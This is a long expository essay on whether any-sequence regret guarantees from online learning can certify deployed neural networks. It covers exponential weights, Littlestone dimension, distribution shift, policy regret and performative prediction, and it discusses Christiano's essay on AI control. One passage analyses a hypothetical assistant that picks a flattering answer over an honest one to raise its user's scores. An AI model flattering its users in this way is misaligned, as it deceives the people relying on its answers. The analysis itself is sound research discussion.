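# Can online learning guarantees certify deployed neural networks?

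## Online learning, regret and what a certificate must state

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that treats prediction as a repeated game. In each round a learner predicts, sees the outcome, suffers a loss and may update before the next round. The idea has roots in game theory, where the statistician James Hannan described in 1957 a randomised strategy whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice. In 1988 Nick Littlestone gave computer scientists the version that counts mistakes. Unusually, many of the field's theorems are any-sequence guarantees, meaning that they hold for every sequence of data, including one that an opponent assembles to make the learner fail.

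Such theorems could help developers certify neural networks. Certifying a deployed network means stating in advance, with a proof, how well it will perform in use. Developers usually train a network on part of a dataset, test it on the rest, and release it. The test result carries over to use only if the data in use resemble the test data, and Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) observe in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* that in many applications independence is hard to justify and harder to verify. An any-sequence guarantee looks useful for certification because it needs no assumption about where the data come from, but how useful it is depends on exactly what the theorems promise.

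### The game, round by round

The game lasts T rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The learner receives an input, such as an email.
2. The learner predicts a label for it, such as "spam".
3. The environment reveals the true label.
4. The learner suffers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. For yes/no labels the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.
5. The learner may update its way of predicting.

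The theory imagines that an adversary supplies the inputs and labels in these steps, which do not involve probability. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) gives the standard definitions, in which an oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance and an adaptive one chooses each item after seeing what the learner did before. Weather is a fair example of an oblivious source, because tomorrow's rain does not depend on today's forecast. Spammers who reword their messages after a filter blocks them are adaptive.

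No learner can promise a small total loss in this game. If the labels are fair coin flips, every learner errs on about half of them. The theory therefore scores the learner against a benchmark, and Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows where the benchmark comes from with a guessing game. Each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player pays the squared difference. Suppose first that the numbers are independent draws from one distribution. The best possible strategy is then to guess the distribution's mean every time, and a natural score is the player's total payment minus the payment of that best constant guess. Orabona then drops the assumption about the draws and keeps the score. The result is regret:

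Regret = (the learner's total loss over T rounds) − (the total loss of the best fixed predictor in the comparison class on the same T rounds)

The comparison class is the set of predictors the learner competes against. In the guessing game it contains every constant guess, and for a spam filter it might contain 1,000 candidate filters. The best predictor in the class is chosen in hindsight, using the whole sequence, while the learner has to predict before the sequence is complete. Both total losses are computed on the data that actually arose, which is a limitation when users react to predictions. Policy regret is a different quantity that uses the data the alternative predictor would have produced.

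Regret can still stay very small. In the guessing game, the player can achieve this by guessing the average of all the numbers so far. Orabona proves that this strategy's regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T on every sequence, a bound of about 59 after a million rounds. The proof uses the fact that one more number can move the average of t numbers only by an amount of order 1/t, so the player is never far behind the best constant guess. It does not assume that the future resembles the past.

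Guarantees for independent data assume that every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A predictor's risk is its expected loss on the next draw, and the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the chosen predictor's risk is at most ε. In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi points out that risk is undefined in online learning because there is no distribution, and that there is no single predictor because the learner keeps changing. Regret instead describes how a procedure performs on one particular sequence. If an online learner runs on independent data, however, online-to-batch conversion turns its successive predictors into a single predictor with a risk guarantee.

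### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm for a finite comparison class is exponential weights, which can combine any N predictors. Every predictor starts with weight 1. In each round the learner predicts the weighted average of the N predictions. Once the true label is known, the learner multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. The weights of predictors with higher losses shrink faster, and a larger η speeds this up.

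Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that if losses lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is a convex function of the prediction, then on every sequence

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N. At the end, W is at least the weight of the best predictor, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that predictor's total loss. So ln W falls by at most ηL\* + ln N overall. Hoeffding's lemma shows that ln W falls in each round by at least η times the learner's loss in that round, minus η²/8. Summing this over T rounds and comparing it with the upper limit on the total fall gives the bound. The proof does not assume that the data are random.

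Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and minimises their sum:

Regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

Take N = 1,000 predictors and T = 1,000,000 rounds. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.91, so the bound is √(3,454,000), or about 1,860 excess losses, which is about 0.19% per round. If the best of the 1,000 predictors has an average loss of 3%, the learner's average loss is at most 3.19%, whatever the data.

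The number of rounds matters much more than the number of predictors. Increasing the predictors from a thousand to a million raises the bound only to about 2,630, while reducing the rounds from a million to 10,000 raises the excess per round tenfold, to 1.9%. Because the guarantee must hold for every sequence, the learner cannot commit to one predictor early. The learning rate in the worked example is only about 0.0074, so a predictor that has fallen 100 losses behind a rival still carries nearly half the rival's weight.

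These figures are close to the best possible. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no algorithm can improve the constant in general. Their argument works even when the labels are fair coin flips and the N predictors also guess at random. Every learner then loses T/2 on average, but the best of the random predictors does noticeably better by chance. For 1,000 predictors and a million rounds, its expected lead is about 1,620, so no learner can guarantee a regret below that.

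*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) closed the remaining gap for exponential weights itself. It constructs a sequence on which the algorithm's regret reaches √(T ln N / 2) as T grows, for any even N. For most of the game, one half of the predictors succeeds in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, so the algorithm repeatedly puts slightly more weight on the half about to fail. Then a single predictor succeeds alone for the last stretch, and the algorithm takes time to move its weight there. The alternating phase adds about ηT/8 to the regret and the final stretch adds about (ln N)/η, which are the two terms of the bound.

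The best η depends on T, but a deployment rarely has a known end date. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore let η shrink over time, which roughly doubles the regret bound, to about 3,720 in the example, or 0.37% per round. The bound can be much lower on easy sequences, where the best predictor loses little. If the learner knows L\* in advance, suitable tuning gives a regret of at most √(2L\* ln N) + ln N. Over a million rounds, this is about 380 if the best predictor loses 10,000, and about 7 if it loses nothing.

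A learner that makes yes/no decisions also needs randomness. A spam filter must deliver or block each message, so it cannot output an average. If the filter is deterministic, an adversary can work out each prediction and declare the opposite label, so the filter errs in all T rounds. One of the two constant predictors, "always spam" and "never spam", must be right at least half the time, so the regret is at least T/2. Orabona describes a solution in which the learner picks one predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The adversary may know the current weights and every past draw, but must fix the label before the current draw. The bound then holds for the expected number of mistakes, averaged over the learner's own random draws.

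### What an adversary can make unlearnable

Exponential weights needs a finite number of predictors, N. Neural networks and even much simpler predictors form infinite classes because their parameters vary continuously. Some infinite classes can be learned from independent data but not from adversarial data. Two measures of a class's richness describe this difference.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It determines roughly how many independent examples learning requires. When some function in the class labels every input correctly, achieving an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε examples. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits this result to Steve Hanneke.

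The Littlestone dimension is defined using trees in which each node holds an input, and the label given to that input decides which branch comes next. It is the depth of the deepest full tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some member of the class. An adversary can walk down such a tree, contradicting the learner at each node, and some member of the class will still agree with every label. Littlestone proved that this depth equals the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic online learner when some member of the class is always right. The VC dimension is defined the same way, except that all nodes at the same level must hold the same input, so it never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) shows that the Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of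 predictors in the class.

Threshold functions on a line show how far apart the two can be. A threshold function has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and gives label 1 to every input x ≤ θ and label 0 to the rest. An alarm that sounds below a fixed pressure is an example. The class of threshold functions has VC dimension 1, because a single input can receive either label, but no threshold function gives label 0 to the smaller of two inputs and label 1 to the larger.

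This class is very easy to learn from independent data. Suppose the learner sets its threshold at the largest training input labeled 1. It then errs only on inputs between that threshold and the true θ. Its error rate can exceed 1% only if every training example falls outside the interval just below θ that contains 1% of the probability. With m examples, the chance of this is at most 0.99^m, which is below 1% for m = 459.

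If an adversary chooses the inputs, it can force a mistake in every round. It starts with x = 1/2, waits for the prediction and declares the opposite label. If that label is 1, the true θ must be at least 1/2 and the next input is 3/4. If the label is 0, the next input is 1/4. Each round halves the interval in which θ could lie. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, but every threshold still in the interval agrees with all the labels. The best threshold in hindsight has therefore made no mistakes, and the regret is T, the largest possible value. Because the adversary can do this for any T, the Littlestone dimension of the class is infinite.

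Randomising does not help the learner here. The adversary can choose all the labels by coin flips before the game begins and place the inputs so that some threshold fits every label. Any learner then makes T/2 mistakes in expectation. This adversary is oblivious, so it forces these mistakes without reacting to the learner. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) states more generally that a class is learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive. The same paper calls the classes that meet this condition somewhat contrived.

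Real sensors have finite precision, so a learner has only finitely many thresholds to distinguish. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, recount that an optimal learner makes exactly ⌊log₂ c⌋ mistakes in the worst case on a class of c thresholds. That is 9 mistakes for 1,000 thresholds, and 32 if θ is any 32-bit number. Their own exact formula for intervals, which have two endpoints, gives 18 mistakes on a scale of 1,000 points. Finite precision thus keeps the number of mistakes small for a class with one or two parameters, even against an adversary. But this argument relies on counting the predictors in the class, and their number grows quickly with the number of parameters.

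This difficulty arises even in the smallest neural networks. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, consider a network with one input neuron and one output neuron that outputs only a sign. This network is in effect a threshold function, so an adversary can force unlimited mistakes on any learner by repeatedly halving the interval that could contain the threshold. They avoid this by assuming a margin, meaning that no input falls within some distance γ of the boundary, which limits the adversary to about log₂(1/γ) halvings. Another remedy is to assume a smoothed adversary, which must draw each input from a distribution that does not concentrate on a tiny region. Both remedies require assumptions about the data, which a guarantee for any sequence was meant to avoid.

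### The five parts of a certificate

A regret theorem can serve as a certificate only if someone can check that it applies to a given system and base a decision on it. A certificate must therefore state five things: the object certified, the property it has, how long the property holds, the conditions under which it holds, and a number small enough to act on. The table lists these for the two worked cases above.

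| Part | Threshold learned from 459 independent examples | Exponential weights over 1,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One fixed threshold | The whole updating procedure |
| Property | Error rate on new draws | Loss in excess of the best single predictor |
| Period | As long as the distribution stays the same | 1,000,000 rounds |
| Conditions | Independent draws from one distribution; some threshold is always right | Losses between 0 and 1; the true label arrives after every round; the adversary cannot foresee the learner's random draws |
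| Number | At most 1%, except with probability 1% | At most 0.19% per round |

The 0.19% figure applies to a procedure that reweights its predictors after every round. If an operator stops the updates after a month and keeps the last set of weights, the bound no longer applies to the resulting system.

The period matters because the bound limits only the total regret over that period. A regret of 1,860 over a million rounds could come from 1,860 consecutive mistakes in a single afternoon.

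The any-sequence guarantee also has conditions, but they apply to the set-up of the game rather than the data. The learner must receive feedback on how every predictor would have done, which deployed systems often cannot supply. Cesa-Bianchi's foreword gives the example of a spam filter that receives user feedback only on the emails that reached the inbox. The guarantee also depends on the scale of the losses. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the exponential weights theorem for losses between 0 and some larger value L, and with the learning rate tuned to match, the bound grows in proportion to L. If the worst error incurs 100 times the loss of an ordinary one, the bound on excess loss rises from 1,860 to 186,000 ordinary errors.

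An operator needs a bound tight enough to affect the decision. A hospital that will accept an error rate of 2% can use a bound of 1.5% but not one of 60%. A bound of 100% is vacuous because it holds for every predictor.

### Low regret is a relative achievement

A certificate can have all five parts in order and still describe a bad system, because regret compares the learner only with the best predictor in the comparison class, which may itself be poor. Suppose all 1,000 predictors learned to recognise last year's fraud, and fraudsters have since changed their methods. If the best predictor now errs on 40% of transactions, exponential weights may err on 40.19% and still satisfy its guarantee. In the extreme case, the class contains only "always yes" and "always no". When the labels are evenly balanced, both predictors err half the time, so a learner that tosses a coin has an expected regret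 of about zero.

The absolute performance of the learner is therefore a sum of two terms:

learner's average loss ≤ best predictor's average loss + regret bound / T

Online learning theory gives the second term in advance but not the first, because, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note, L\* becomes available only after the last round. A larger and better class may lower L\*, and while the class stays finite, this increases ln N only modestly. But for a class as rich as all thresholds on a line, the second term can be as large as 100%.

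Guarantees for independent data are often relative too, because they compare the chosen predictor with the best in a class. But a developer with independent data can measure the missing term before release. The error rate on 10,000 fresh test examples lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. No such test exists for an arbitrary sequence, because an adversary can behave well until the testing ends. The operator can still keep a running score of every predictor in the class as labels come in, and will know the system's absolute error rate for each month once that month is over.

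## Why guarantees for any data sequence suit changing data and reacting users

A relative guarantee is much weaker than a measured error rate, so it is useful only if measured error rates stop being reliable once a system is in use. The argument is that they do, because the data a system receives drift away from the data its developer tested it on, and users change their behaviour in response to the system. Nobody can therefore be sure what distribution future data will follow, so a guarantee should not assume one.

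Evidence can show whether data drift and users react, but it can't by itself show that a guarantee must hold for any data sequence. A guarantee could drop the assumption of one fixed distribution and still assume something milder, such as a limit on how sharply the data can concentrate.

### Christiano's case for online guarantees

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in an early essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*, where "AI control" means keeping AI systems working as their operators intend. Christiano asks what developers could safely build if they had an AI that was good at some task, such as prediction. Answering that before the AI exists requires a precise definition of "predicts well". Christiano proposes choosing a comparison class, such as every strategy a living human could carry out, and requiring the AI to do about as well as the best member of that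 class.

The essay then compares two ways of making this precise, batch guarantees and online guarantees. A batch guarantee covers a new example from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano considers it almost impossible to use rigorously in a realistic setting, because data collected after training normally come from a different distribution. An online guarantee holds for any data sequence, so it still applies when the data change.

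Christiano also judged the online guarantee almost as easy to obtain as the batch one. That judgment is fair for a finite class but wrong for threshold functions, which are easy to learn from independent data but impossible to learn against an adversary.

Christiano admits in the essay that such guarantees are "pretty crude". Even when an algorithm is designed to have an online guarantee, the guarantee describes its performance poorly. For example, the general bound for exponential weights is far above its regret on easy sequences. But he argues that every precise description has this problem, and that a crude one still helps researchers find algorithms worth studying.

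The argument also applies only to questions whose answers eventually become known. Christiano is sceptical of plans that train a system on questions people can answer and then rely on it for questions they cannot. Many different rules fit the known answers, and no online guarantee favours the right one.

### How much deployed data shift

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested the premise about shift on real conversations. They took the English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million user queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, and split them by time, type of user and place. They trained three small open language models on each of 27 training sets, then had each trained model answer prompts from a different period, group or place. A second model, with the same design and amount of training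 data but trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, answered them too. GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged which answer was better.

The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between types of user. A mismatch in time alone had a milder effect. In one case, a model trained on the first few months of data lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from month 7, tied 15% and won about 30%.

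These results support the premise that data shift, with some limits. Losing a comparison means giving the worse of two answers, which may still be good, so the 73% is not an error rate. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and specialised in one group of users, and a large model trained on far more varied data may be less affected by shift. The study also shows changing data, which are very different from data chosen by an adversary. A guarantee for any data sequence covers both changing and adversarial data, and its bound is larger because it must cover the adversary.

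### A certificate before and after a shift

For example, a payment company might have ten fraud filters. Filter A misclassifies 2% of 10,000 fresh test transactions. If future transactions are independent draws from the same distribution, the company can certify with 95% confidence that A's error rate is at most 3.4%.

The company then processes 100,000 transactions, and halfway through, fraudsters change their methods. Filter A's error rate rises to 30%, while filter B's falls from 10% to 5%. The company could instead have run the randomised version of exponential weights over all ten filters.

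| | Errors in the first 50,000 | Errors in the last 50,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| Filter B | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Each of the other eight | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Exponential weights, expected | about 1,200 | about 6,500 | about 7,700 |

The certificate for filter A fails because its condition no longer holds. A's error rate over the whole period is 16%, nearly five times the certified limit. The regret bound holds despite the shift. For ten predictors and 100,000 rounds, it is √(100,000 × ln 10 / 2), or about 339 errors, so the learner's expected total is at most 7,839 errors, or 7.8%.

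That figure depends on filter B being in the class. Without B, the best remaining filter is A, and the same theorem allows an error rate of 16.3%. The company also learns B's total only at the end, so it could not have promised 7.8% in advance.

The regret bound, which compares the learner with a single fixed predictor, does not limit the learner's recovery time either. When the shift comes, filter B is 4,000 errors behind filter A, and it catches up by only 0.25 errors per transaction. The learner therefore keeps relying mainly on A for about 16,000 transactions, with an error rate near 30%. An employee watching A's error rate would notice the change within a few hundred transactions and could switch to B, for a total of roughly 3,500 errors. Some online learners have guarantees that compare them with sequences of predictors that switch a limited number of times, and these learners would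 recover faster.

### When users react

The second premise is that people respond to predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) lists election polls, traffic estimates, chatbots and AI assistants among the systems with such effects. A traffic forecast can become wrong when drivers crowd onto the recommended route. Because people click on whatever ranks highest, recommending an item can also produce the clicks that were predicted for it.

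Retraining passes these effects on to later models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes this loop in language model systems that learn from data they helped produce, where errors in an early model alter the next model's data.

Online learning bounds remain true when users react to the learner, because the theorems allow an adaptive adversary. Voitovych and colleagues name recommendation systems and financial markets as places where the data respond to the learner in this way. But ordinary regret compares predictors on the data the learner actually saw, even though another predictor would have seen different data.

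The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. In each round two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, while one who always cooperates gets 3 points every round. The table gives the totals over 100 rounds, with "always cooperate" and "always defect" as the comparison class.

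| Learner's strategy | Points | Ordinary regret | Shortfall against the better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Ordinary regret holds the opponent's actual moves fixed. Always defecting has zero regret because tit-for-tat cooperated once and then defected 99 times, and cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3 points. Always cooperating has a regret of 200 because tit-for-tat cooperated all 100 times, and defecting against those moves would have earned 500 points. No player could have earned those 500 points, since tit-for-tat would have retaliated from the second round.

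Ordinary regret thus favours the strategy that loses about 2 points per round. De Farias and Megiddo point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that standard algorithms for combining predictors learn to defect here. These algorithms score every option against the opponent's latest move, so they don't account for how their own cooperation affects the opponent's. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* finds that the regret of steady cooperation grows linearly with the number of rounds.

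### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that includes the reaction:

Policy regret = (the learner's total loss) − (the lowest total loss that any one predictor in the comparison class would have suffered if the learner had used it from the first round)

Policy regret equals ordinary regret against an oblivious adversary, because the learner's choices don't change the data. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of 196 points after 100 rounds, which is the shortfall in the table.

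Policy regret is a better measure, but no learner can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. Suppose there are two actions, and the learner opens with one of them, y, with probability at least 1/2. If the learner opens with y, the adversary gives both actions a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise, it gives both a loss of 0 in every round. Over a million rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least about 500,000, while always playing the other action would have led to no loss. The ordinary regret is zero because both actions have the same loss after the first round.

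The difficulty can arise even without a hostile opponent. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) gives an example in which Alice could average 2 points per round with either of two possible partners. To do so, she must play a certain action at some point with one partner but never play it with the other. Alice does not know which partner she has, so the best she can do is choose at random and expect an average of 1.5.

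A learner can do better if the adversary forgets. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's current action and its last m actions. They study bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Their method takes an ordinary online algorithm and slows it down:

1. The algorithm chooses an action.
2. The learner repeats that action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
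3. The learner reports the average loss over the batch to the algorithm as if it were one round.

Only the first m rounds of each batch reflect earlier actions. In the remaining rounds, the adversary responds as it would if the learner had always played the current action. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, then

Policy regret ≤ τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term accounts for the regret from updating less often, and the second for the regret from rounds in which the adversary's response still depends on earlier actions. With a standard bandit algorithm and a suitable τ, the bound grows as T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) for ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports a matching lower bound, so no bandit algorithm can improve on that rate.

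The bound depends heavily on how many past actions the adversary remembers. With two available actions, a million rounds and a memory of one action, the bound is about 42,700, or 4.3% per round, compared with about 0.3% for the same algorithm's ordinary regret bound. If the adversary remembers 1,000 actions, the best batch length is about 7,400 rounds and the bound rises to 41% per round. An operator relying on this theorem would have to keep each version of a system unchanged for longer than users remember the previous one. That could take months, since someone misled by a chatbot in March may still distrust it in December.

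Limited memory can also be harder to establish than it seems. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) studies players who react to both sides' past moves. A player who looks back only one round can still carry older information forward in its own moves. For example, if a player cooperates only when both sides cooperated in the previous round, a single defection by the learner makes that player defect for ever. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of older events fades exponentially, and they prove that some limit on memory is necessary.

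Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that low ordinary regret can be harmful. In their example, a learner who repeats the same action earns ½ per round. Switching after two identical actions earns 1 for that round, but any round that follows two different actions earns 0. Always repeating one action is the best policy, yet its ordinary regret is ½ per round, because switching in any given round would have earned 1. Every learner with low ordinary regret eventually earns almost nothing per round.

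The same paper finds that the conflict disappears when both players follow stable learning algorithms with low ordinary regret. An algorithm is stable if a few recent observations barely change what it does next, as with exponential weights. Ordinary regret may therefore be adequate for users who adjust gradually in their own interest, but it is a poor guide when users retaliate or leave after one bad experience.

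### Performative prediction

Policy regret describes reactions round by round. Perdomo and colleagues study how a whole population reacts to a model, a setting they call performative prediction. Their main tool, the distribution map, assigns each model the data distribution that results from deploying it. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution.

Suppose a group of the bank's borrowers defaults 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 30% of the time at a high one. If the bank predicts 30%, it charges the high rate and 30% default. If it predicts 10%, it charges the low rate and 10% default. Both predictions are correct once the bank acts on them, and retraining on the new data leaves either one unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

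A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. With squared loss, the expected loss is 0.21 for predicting 30% and 0.09 for predicting 10%, so only the second is optimal. Always predicting 30% has almost no ordinary regret, because no other constant prediction does noticeably better on the defaults that occurred. Its policy regret is about 0.12 per borrower.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that low regret leads to stability. If a deterministic online algorithm with low regret runs for T rounds, choosing uniformly at random among the T models it used gives a mixture that is, in expectation, stable up to an error of Regret/T. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond to the models, because the regret bound holds against an adaptive adversary and the population can be treated as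 that adversary.

Randomising matters because a single stable model may not exist. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past data produces predictions that approach ½, and a random mixture of those predictions is stable.

This is the strongest result in favour of any-sequence guarantees for reacting users. If the mixture is stable, no other model in the class would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. But the bank that predicts 30% satisfies the same condition. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be arbitrarily worse than optimal ones, and that methods designed to find stable models in some cases converge to the one with the highest performative risk.

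Ordinary retraining, without a mixture, needs stronger conditions to converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the model's parameters and if small changes to the model change the data little enough. They also show that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and both the loss and the data change gradually. Neural networks generally lack this convexity, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

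Hardt considers models that strongly influence the data. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 10 minutes of watch time and every predicted minute adds 2 more, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Starting from a prediction of zero, repeated retraining gives predictions of 10, 30, 70 and then 150 minutes, and they keep growing. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. With a penalty weight of 2, the prediction settles at 10 minutes, and the ranking of videos then follows their quality. But viewers watch for 30 minutes, so the stable prediction is 20 minutes too low.

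### Two readings of a payoff

If a system's actions affect how people score it, a guarantee must specify whether the system gets credit for that effect. Christiano's essay describes a game in which an agent receives an input, chooses an output and then learns a payoff function, which gives a score to every possible output. A human user might supply the scores, and the agent's output might already have influenced them. Christiano distinguishes two readings:

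- **Fixed payoff:** the agent predicts the payoff function and chooses the output with the highest expected score. The guarantee holds for any fixed sequence of inputs and payoff functions.
- **Responsive payoff:** for each output, the agent predicts what the payoff function would be if it chose that output, and picks the output that leads to the highest score. The guarantee holds for any fixed sequence of inputs and rules linking outputs to payoff functions.

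Suppose an assistant can give an honest answer or a flattering one. After an honest answer, the user would score honesty 0.7 and flattery 0.4. Flattery makes the user more generous, so after a flattering answer the scores rise to 1.0 and 0.9. With a fixed payoff, the assistant chooses honesty, which scores higher in both cases. With a responsive payoff, it compares 0.7 for honesty with 0.9 for flattery and chooses flattery.

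Christiano prefers the fixed reading for AI control because, he says, such guarantees are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful. He does not say why they seem more useful, but it may be because the assistant gets no credit under the fixed reading for making its judge more generous, as in the flattery example.

But flattery here has the same structure as cooperation with tit-for-tat. Each scores lower than the alternative if the other side's response is held fixed, and higher when that response is taken into account. A rule that ignores responses therefore prevents both. To choose between the readings, we have to judge whether a particular reaction is a real benefit, which we can't determine from the scores alone.

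A responsive payoff is harder to learn from because the agent sees only the result of the output it chose, which is called bandit feedback. With a fixed payoff, it learns how every output would have scored, as exponential weights requires. For 1,000 options and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 0.19% per round with exponential weights and about 22% with the bandit algorithm that Arora, Dekel and Tewari use.

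## How strong the comparison class can be

Low regret is of little use if even the best predictor in the comparison class makes many errors. The any-sequence guarantees that a computer can achieve quickly are mostly for comparison with either a short list of predictors or linear predictors, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Deployed neural networks are usually far more capable than linear predictors, so a guarantee of matching the best linear predictor may allow many more errors than the network already makes.

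Suppose fraud occurs exactly when one of two warning signs is present without the other, and the four combinations of signs are equally common. Every linear predictor gets at least one combination wrong, so the best one errs on 25% of transactions. A learner with zero regret against linear predictors may therefore also err on 25%, even though a network with two hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the output, can classify all four combinations correctly.

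The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a fast and simple algorithm for learning linear predictors. It starts with all its weights at zero. After each mistake, it adds the input to its weights if the correct label was +1 and subtracts it if the label was −1. Suppose every input has length at most 1 and some linear predictor classifies them all correctly with margin γ. Each mistake moves the weights at least γ in that predictor's direction and raises their squared length by at most 1. After M mistakes, the length of the weights is at least Mγ and at most √M, so M is at most 1/γ². A margin of 0.1 limits the Perceptron to 100 mistakes on any such sequence, however many features each input has.

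### Networks of sign neurons

Daniely and colleagues use the Perceptron as a building block for learning whole networks. The networks may have any number of neurons and layers, and each neuron outputs only a sign, +1 or −1. Each example is a d-dimensional vector of length at most 1, and some target network labels every example correctly. The margin condition requires every example to lie at least γ from the boundary of every neuron in the first hidden layer.

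Each first-layer neuron splits the input space in two along a flat boundary. Together these boundaries divide the space into regions, which the later layers label. The number of mistakes depends on how many regions can contain examples. Daniely and colleagues measure this with the totally separable packing number, TS(d, γ). It is the largest number of points that fit in a ball of radius 1 such that, for every pair, some flat boundary separates the two and stays at least γ away from all the points.

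Their learner makes at most about TS(d, γ)/γ² mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. It works as follows:

1. The proof shows that at most TS(d, γ) of the first-layer neurons matter, however wide the target network is.
2. The learner creates a large set of candidate predictors. Each candidate simulates that many Perceptrons and follows a fixed schedule of the rounds in which each one updates.
3. One candidate's schedule matches the mistakes that real Perceptrons would make when learning the target's neurons, which is at most 1/γ² mistakes per neuron.
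4. The learner follows the weighted majority of the candidates, and after each mistake it halves the weight of every candidate that was wrong.

The packing number also gives a lower bound on the number of mistakes. The adversary presents the points of the largest packing one by one and gives each the label that the learner did not predict, so the learner is wrong on every point. Daniely and colleagues construct a network with two hidden layers that fits the resulting labels, whatever they are.

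With 100 inputs, the number of such points is enormous. Cutting the largest cube inside the ball in half along each of its 100 axes gives 2^100 cells, about 10^30, and the centre of each cell is 0.05 from the nearest cut. An adversary can therefore make the learner wrong in every round of any realistic deployment, even though the target network has a margin of 0.05. That margin is not unusually small, since an input of length 1 spread evenly over 100 coordinates has a value of 0.1 in each.

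The target network can also be a realistic size. The construction uses one second-layer neuron for each region labeled +1, so a million rounds require at most a million of these neurons. With 100 weights each, they have at most about 100 million weights in total, fewer than many deployed networks have. The exponential lower bound applies when the margin is at most 1/(2√d). For larger margins, the lower bound that Daniely and colleagues prove falls to about d mistakes.

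Two restrictions remove the bound's dependence on the input dimension d. In the multi-index model, the target's output depends on only k directions in the input space, which the learner is not given. For example, a network that takes 100 measurements as input but uses only two weighted sums of them has k = 2. The bound becomes roughly (1.5/γ)^(k+2).

The other restriction requires a margin of γ at every neuron in every layer. Each neuron's output is then a weighted vote that is never close, so a random sample of about 1/γ⁴ voting neurons gives the same result on every example, and the rest can be ignored. Repeating this argument backwards through L hidden layers leaves about 1/γ^(4L) neurons per output, and the mistake bound is roughly (log Y)/γ^(4L+2) for Y possible labels. With a margin of 0.1, each extra layer multiplies the bound by 10,000. Daniely and colleagues leave open whether this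 exponential growth with depth is necessary.

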